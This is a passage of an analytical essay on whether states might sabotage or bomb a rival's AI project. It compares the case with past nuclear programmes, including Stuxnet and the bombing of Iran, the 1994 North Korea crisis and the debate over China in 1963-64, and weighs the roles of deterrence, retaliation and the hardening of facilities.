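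A rival could also start a conflict somewhere else. The danger is greatest where the rival has a local military advantage that it expects AI to erode. If China's leaders thought that American AI would soon make Taiwan much easier to defend, they might decide to attack the island before that happened. They would also know that a war there could cut off the American project's supply of new chips. Protecting data centers in Texas would not prevent such an attack, so American deterrence in the region would matter more.

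Negotiation is most promising when neither side expects a lasting lead and both fear losing control of the technology. Mueller advises making any rewards continuous and conditional on good behaviour, because a state can easily break its word after receiving a single large concession. For example, the owner might give its rival regular access to some of its AI systems as long as the rival left the project alone. Hardening could make the owner more willing to admit inspectors, since what they learned would be less useful for an attack. But an owner with a secure lead would have less reason to make concessions.

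Daley thinks an agreement to give warning would be easier to reach than a limit on AI capabilities. In his example, the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size in advance and allow it to be monitored, but both could keep developing AI. A country that expected to gain a decisive and permanent advantage would still have good reason to refuse, because warning its rival would put that advantage at risk.

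## What happened when sabotage of nuclear programmes was no longer enough?

No government has yet had to decide whether to bomb a rival's AI project, but several have had to decide whether to bomb a nuclear programme. The United States wanted to stop three hostile states, China, North Korea and Iran, from getting nuclear weapons, and found that covert methods would not be enough. It eventually bombed Iran, alongside Israel, but did not attack the other two. Iran's sites were the best protected of the three, so the strength of the defences cannot by itself explain why the United States attacked only Iran.

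### What Stuxnet did to Natanz

The Stuxnet worm attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel needs a few percent, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, whose rotors turn roughly a thousand times a second. Neither the United States nor Israel has admitted making the worm. David Sanger of the New York Times reported in 2012 that they built it together, partly so that Israel would see less need to bomb Iran.

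The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the worm would have had to arrive on a removable drive. According to Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, its code would then disable the warnings and speed up the centrifuge motors for 15 minutes, towards a speed at which the aluminium rotors would fly apart. About 27 days later it would slow the motors sharply for 50 minutes, and after another 27 days the cycle would begin again. Up to a tenth of these centrifuges broke each year anyway, so operators could easily mistake the damage for ordinary failures.

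Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, or 11 to 12 percent of the 8,692 installed at the peak. Yet the plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose significantly over the same months. Albright and colleagues add that output was still far below what the machines were designed for, so Iran may have produced less than it planned. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the motor controllers the worm targeted.

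Researchers still disagree about how much the attack mattered. A February 2011 update by the same analysts, reported by TradeArabia, concluded that it had slowed the plant's expansion but had not delayed the build-up of enriched uranium. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of any impact inconclusive and thinks the worm may have benefited Tehran. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Growth on that scale rules out crippling damage, but the worm may still have slowed enrichment, because nobody knows how large the stock would have been without it.

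### From sabotage to open attack

In the fifteen years between Stuxnet and the bombing of Natanz, somebody, by most accounts Israel, killed several Iranian nuclear scientists and caused explosions at the plant. Each attack deprived Iran of people or equipment, but some also provoked it. Two days after an explosion cut the power at Natanz in April 2021, Iran announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 percent, much closer to weapons grade than before. It had also built a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom.

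Diplomacy made use of the time that sabotage had gained. Under pressure from sanctions, Iran accepted temporary limits in 2013 and a fuller agreement in 2015. War came only after this diplomacy had failed, with the United States leaving the agreement in 2018 and Iran gradually abandoning the limits.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay argues in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. A saboteur relies on its victim being afraid to start a larger fight. For years, fear of retaliation also restrained Israel and the United States. Israel expected a bombing raid to bring rockets from Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and missiles from Iran itself. The United States worried about its bases in the region and about the Strait of Hormuz, through which a fifth of the world's oil passes.

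By 2025 Israel had less to fear, because it had badly weakened Hezbollah in 2024 and destroyed much of Iran's long-range air defence. Its leaders regarded an Iranian bomb as a threat to their country's existence, and Iran was now enriching uranium to 60 percent. On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended on 24 June, according to the text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

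The Fordow plant was too deep for any Israeli bomb to reach, so American bombers attacked it with the largest conventional bunker-busting bombs in existence. Iran responded by firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, but warned of the attack in advance. This mild response may have made a second campaign look less dangerous than it turned out to be.

### The war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. American officials gave Iran's nuclear programme as a main reason for the war, although most American strikes hit conventional forces, political leaders and arms factories. A truce began on 7 April, but by July the United States and Iran were striking each other again. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American analysts saw the two countries as stuck between peace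 and war.

Iran retaliated much more heavily this time, choking off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and causing a worldwide energy crisis. In late August the strait was still disrupted and the war was draining American military stocks and political support, according to Ben Ari (2026) in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*. Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026) reported that American intelligence concluded soon afterwards that Tehran now thought it understood the limits of American pressure and the value of its hold on the strait.

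A government that goes to war because it expects weak retaliation can be wrong. Iran had no nuclear weapons and had already lost most of its air defences, yet it imposed costs on the world economy.

### How much damage the bombing did

The White House says the June 2025 attack obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities, but American intelligence agencies were more cautious. They thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months before the attack and in about nine months to a year after it, according to The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. Two months of fighting in 2026 did not change the estimate. The IAEA's assessment was also largely unchanged in its first report after the second war began, according to Reuters' *First IAEA report on Iran’s nuclear programme since February shows little change* (2026).

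The accounts conflict less than they appear to, because they measure different things. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that were known to be running, but it apparently did not destroy the uranium. In June 2025, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched a little further. According to The National's *Iran's uranium stockpile probably intact in Isfahan, IAEA's Grossi says* (2026), IAEA director Rafael Grossi believes that almost half of it was in tunnels at Isfahan, the one target that escaped serious damage in 2025. A country with that stockpile needs far fewer centrifuges to make a bomb than one starting from natural uranium.

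If the intelligence estimate is right, the first campaign added roughly six months to the time Iran would need once it decided to build a bomb. The extra time is useful only if other governments notice the decision, and the bombing made that harder. Inspectors left Iran in June 2025 and have not returned to the bombed sites. In its November 2026 report, the IAEA said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

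One example of this loss is the new enrichment site that Iran declared at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day Israel attacked. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

Some evidence suggests that Iran has not recovered. Grossi told the UN Security Council in October that he saw no sign of repairs at the damaged facilities, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). But satellites cannot see into tunnels, and Iran may prefer to build somewhere new. President Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike another site, Pickaxe Mountain, which a report raised the alarm about in September, according to Al-Monitor's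 *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026).

The United States faces a choice over the uranium at Isfahan like the one a hardened AI project would create. America's top general reportedly told senators in 2025 that the tunnels were too deep for the bombs that hit Fordow. Moving the uranium abroad would take either a political agreement or a major American military operation in hostile territory, according to AP's *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is Still at the Isfahan Site* (2026). By mid-November neither had happened. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (2026) reports that the United States and three European governments were still accusing Tehran of stonewalling.

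The attacks may also have given Iran a stronger motive to build a bomb. The IAEA had found no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme before the war. In March 2026 Grossi said he could not rule out that some factions in the government now thought Iran needed a bomb for its safety.

### North Korea

In the spring of 1994 North Korea began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon without letting inspectors make the checks they wanted. The rods held enough plutonium for about five or six bombs. The CIA thought North Korea might already have one or two. American officials feared that more bombs would threaten South Korea and Japan, and that a poor and isolated government might sell plutonium abroad.

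Sabotage played little part in the crisis. North Korea had few computers for hackers to attack and let in almost no foreigners. The Pentagon instead drew up a plan to destroy the reactor from the air. William Perry, who was Secretary of Defense during the crisis, and his colleague Ashton Carter wrote in the Washington Post in 2002 that they had been highly confident the plan would work. The site was above ground, the United States knew every building from satellite images, and North Korea could not have defended it.

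However, they were sure that war would follow. Seoul is about 50 kilometres from the border, within range of North Korean artillery. In *The Two Koreas*, the journalist Don Oberdorfer reports that commanders told President Clinton to expect 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war. That estimate did not include civilian deaths.

On 16 June 1994 Clinton was discussing reinforcements for Korea with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter called from Pyongyang. Carter, who had gone there as a private citizen, said North Korea had offered to freeze its nuclear programme. In October the two governments agreed that North Korea would stop operating the reactor in return for fuel oil and two reactors less suited to making bombs. The deal held back the plutonium programme for eight years. It collapsed after the United States accused North Korea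 of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

Reuters reported in 2015, citing people familiar with the operation, that the United States had tried to attack North Korea's nuclear programme with a worm related to Stuxnet at about the time of the attack on Natanz. The worm would activate when it found Korean-language settings on a computer. American agents never got it onto the machines that ran the programme, because North Korea kept them extremely secret and isolated.

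North Korea's nuclear programme, which a US computer worm failed to sabotage, is the closest known parallel to an AI project hardened against sabotage. The United States did not respond to the failure by bombing. The parallel is imperfect because North Korea had already tested two bombs. A successful worm would have slowed the growth of its arsenal, and the failure left the United States in roughly the same position as before.

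North Korea has since acquired thermonuclear weapons and missiles that can reach the American mainland. Trump threatened it with "fire and fury" in 2017, then met its leader, Kim Jong Un, the following year. The United States still formally calls for North Korea to disarm, but it has lived with a nuclear-armed North Korea for two decades, relying on deterrence, sanctions and its alliance with South Korea.

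### China in 1963 and 1964

President Kennedy thought a nuclear-armed China would be a grave danger. China had fought the United States in Korea a decade earlier, and its leaders talked about nuclear war with alarming calm. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000), William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson used declassified records to reconstruct how the Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered stopping China from getting nuclear weapons.

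In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the Secretary of Defense a list of possible measures against China's nuclear programme. The list included diplomatic pressure, sabotage, a naval blockade, conventional air strikes and a nuclear attack on a selected target. That July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

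The main covert proposal came from Taiwan. In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, asked Washington to help his commandos raid China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could deliver 300 to 500 men to a place as distant as Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. Chiang said they could. But China had recently killed or captured most of the small raiding parties Taiwan had sent. Kennedy, two years after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, wanted much better evidence that a raid would succeed.

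Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, examined the options again in April 1964. He considered open American bombing, bombing by Taiwan, sabotage by agents inside China and an airdrop of Taiwanese commandos. The United States could not be sure it had found every important site, and even a successful attack would probably have delayed China by only a few years. China might have retaliated against Taiwan or American forces in Asia. Johnson thought a few Chinese bombs would change the balance of power very little, since the United States could destroy China if China used them. He concluded that the danger did not justify serious political damage or high military risks.

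President Johnson's senior advisers reached the same view on 15 September. They would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack, although they would consider hitting the sites if war broke out for another reason. They also wanted to find out Moscow's views again. The Soviet ambassador told them his government took a Chinese bomb for granted.

China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, exposing a serious intelligence failure. American analysts had thought that China lacked the material for a test that year and that its first bomb would use plutonium from Baotou. The bomb used uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, about 800 kilometres away, so even a perfect commando raid on Baotou would have left that plant intact.

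The United States adapted by announcing a missile defence system in 1967, which it justified mainly by the Chinese threat, and by helping to negotiate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. President Nixon visited Beijing in 1972.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking. After border battles in 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react if Moscow destroyed China's nuclear sites. By then China had nuclear weapons but few ways to deliver them. Soviet threats led China's leaders to prepare for war and agree to talks about the border, but not to give up their nuclear programme.

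### Retaliation and protection

The table compares the three American cases.

| | Iran | North Korea | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert options | Stuxnet, explosions, assassinations | Few in 1994; a failed cyber operation later | Agents or Taiwanese commandos |
| Why they fell short | Iran replaced its losses and kept enriching | The computers were secret and isolated | Sites were remote and poorly understood |
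| Perceived stakes | Survival, for Israel | Threat to allies; sale of plutonium | Grave for Kennedy; modest for later advisers |
| Retaliation feared | Less by 2025 than before | A war that could devastate Seoul | A wider war in Asia |
| Protection from bombing | Strong at Fordow and Isfahan | Weak in 1994 | Weak, but not all sites were known |
| Next step | Bombing in 2025, war in 2026 | A deal, then deterrence | Acceptance and deterrence |

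The cases support both predictions about hardening. Iran's opponents escalated, while North Korea's and China's gave up on force. But protection did not decide which sites were attacked, since the United States bombed the deeply buried site at Fordow and never bombed the more exposed one at Yongbyon.

Fear of retaliation explains better than the protection of facilities why states held back from attacking, above all in Korea, where the Pentagon expected an attack to succeed but to start an unbearable war. Iran's history also supports this explanation, because Israel attacked only after Iran's allies and air defences had weakened, even though Iran's facilities had become better protected between 2009 and 2025. Protection still affected how the facilities were attacked, since it led to the use of American bombers, and it has so far kept the uranium at Isfahan out of reach.

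Fear of retaliation is a weaker explanation for American restraint toward China. American officials worried about a wider war, but they also doubted that a Chinese bomb was worth fighting over. If they had thought it would let China defeat the United States, they might have accepted much greater risks. Iran is also hard to interpret, because several things changed at once. Its uranium was closer to weapons grade, the 2015 agreement had collapsed, and leaders in Washington and Jerusalem were more willing to use force.

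The usual pressure towards preventive war was also present with North Korea and China, and in both cases it was not enough.

### A wider set of cases

Three famous crises are a poor sample, because historians tend to remember the programmes that a state nearly bombed. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied a larger set of nuclear programmes, in states without nuclear weapons from 1941 to 2000, including programmes that nobody thought of attacking. They counted both attacks and cases where a state seriously considered attacking.

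They found that a state was more likely to attack another's nuclear programme, or seriously consider it, if the two had already fought each other, if the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and if their foreign-policy interests were very different. China, North Korea and Iran all fit that description from Washington's point of view. The three cases are therefore typical of programmes that alarmed a rival, but not of nuclear programmes in general. Most states that saw another country working towards a bomb never seriously considered attacking it.

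Because these conditions were present in all three cases, they cannot explain why only Iran was bombed. The study also groups attacks with serious plans to attack, so it is better evidence about what alarms governments enough to consider an attack than about what stops them at the last moment. It cannot test the effect of threatened nuclear retaliation, because the countries targeted did not yet have nuclear weapons.

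Later cases do not fill that gap. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007 and attacked Iran in 2025, but neither Syria nor Iran had nuclear weapons. One exception is Iraq, which fired missiles towards Israel's reactor at Dimona in 1991. However, an American-led coalition was already bombing Iraq heavily, so Iraq had less to lose than a government choosing whether to start a war.

Applied to AI, the findings suggest that the United States would be more likely to consider attacking a Chinese project than China would be to consider attacking an American one, because only China is an autocracy. This inference is tentative because the study explains fear of nuclear weapons rather than AI, and a Chinese government might be just as frightened of a democracy with superintelligence.

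### How far the cases apply to AI

In all three cases the United States could have destroyed its opponent without risking its own survival, and it still held back twice. If the United States or China attacked the other today, it would be risking its own cities. If retaliation deterred Washington in 1994, it should deter either government more strongly now, provided that both see the stakes as similar.

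The nuclear precedents may not apply to superintelligence. A new nuclear state gains a deterrent, but it cannot safely attack a country that can destroy it in return. Robert Johnson could therefore argue in 1964 that China's bomb would change little. A government that expected a rival to disarm it with superintelligence could not rely on that reasoning, and might accept risks that Johnson thought foolish. American leaders in 1964 also knew what a nuclear weapon could do, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence.

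Uranium is easier to track than progress in AI. Inspectors could weigh Iran's stockpile to a tenth of a kilogram and measure how close it was to weapons grade, but they still lost track of it once the bombing began. No equivalent measurement exists for an AI model. Analysts also misidentified the source of China's first bomb, even though they had years of photographs of large industrial plants to study, and an algorithm leaves much less to photograph.

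AI would also be harder for an attacker to remove than a nuclear programme. Iran cannot copy enriched uranium the way a developer can copy a model, so filling tunnels with rubble might keep Iran from using the uranium it has. Export controls make centrifuges, which are specialised machines, hard to replace, whereas AI companies buy chips in enormous numbers for ordinary business. A single attack on a data center would therefore probably achieve less than one on a nuclear plant.

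Most of the world had agreed that Iran and North Korea should not build nuclear weapons, and both had signed a treaty promising not to. The treaty gave inspectors the right to visit and gave other governments legal grounds to complain when the visits stopped. Even so, the attacks on Iran were controversial. A state that bombed a commercial AI company could not cite a broken treaty, and it would also harm the company's customers, including some in the attacking country.
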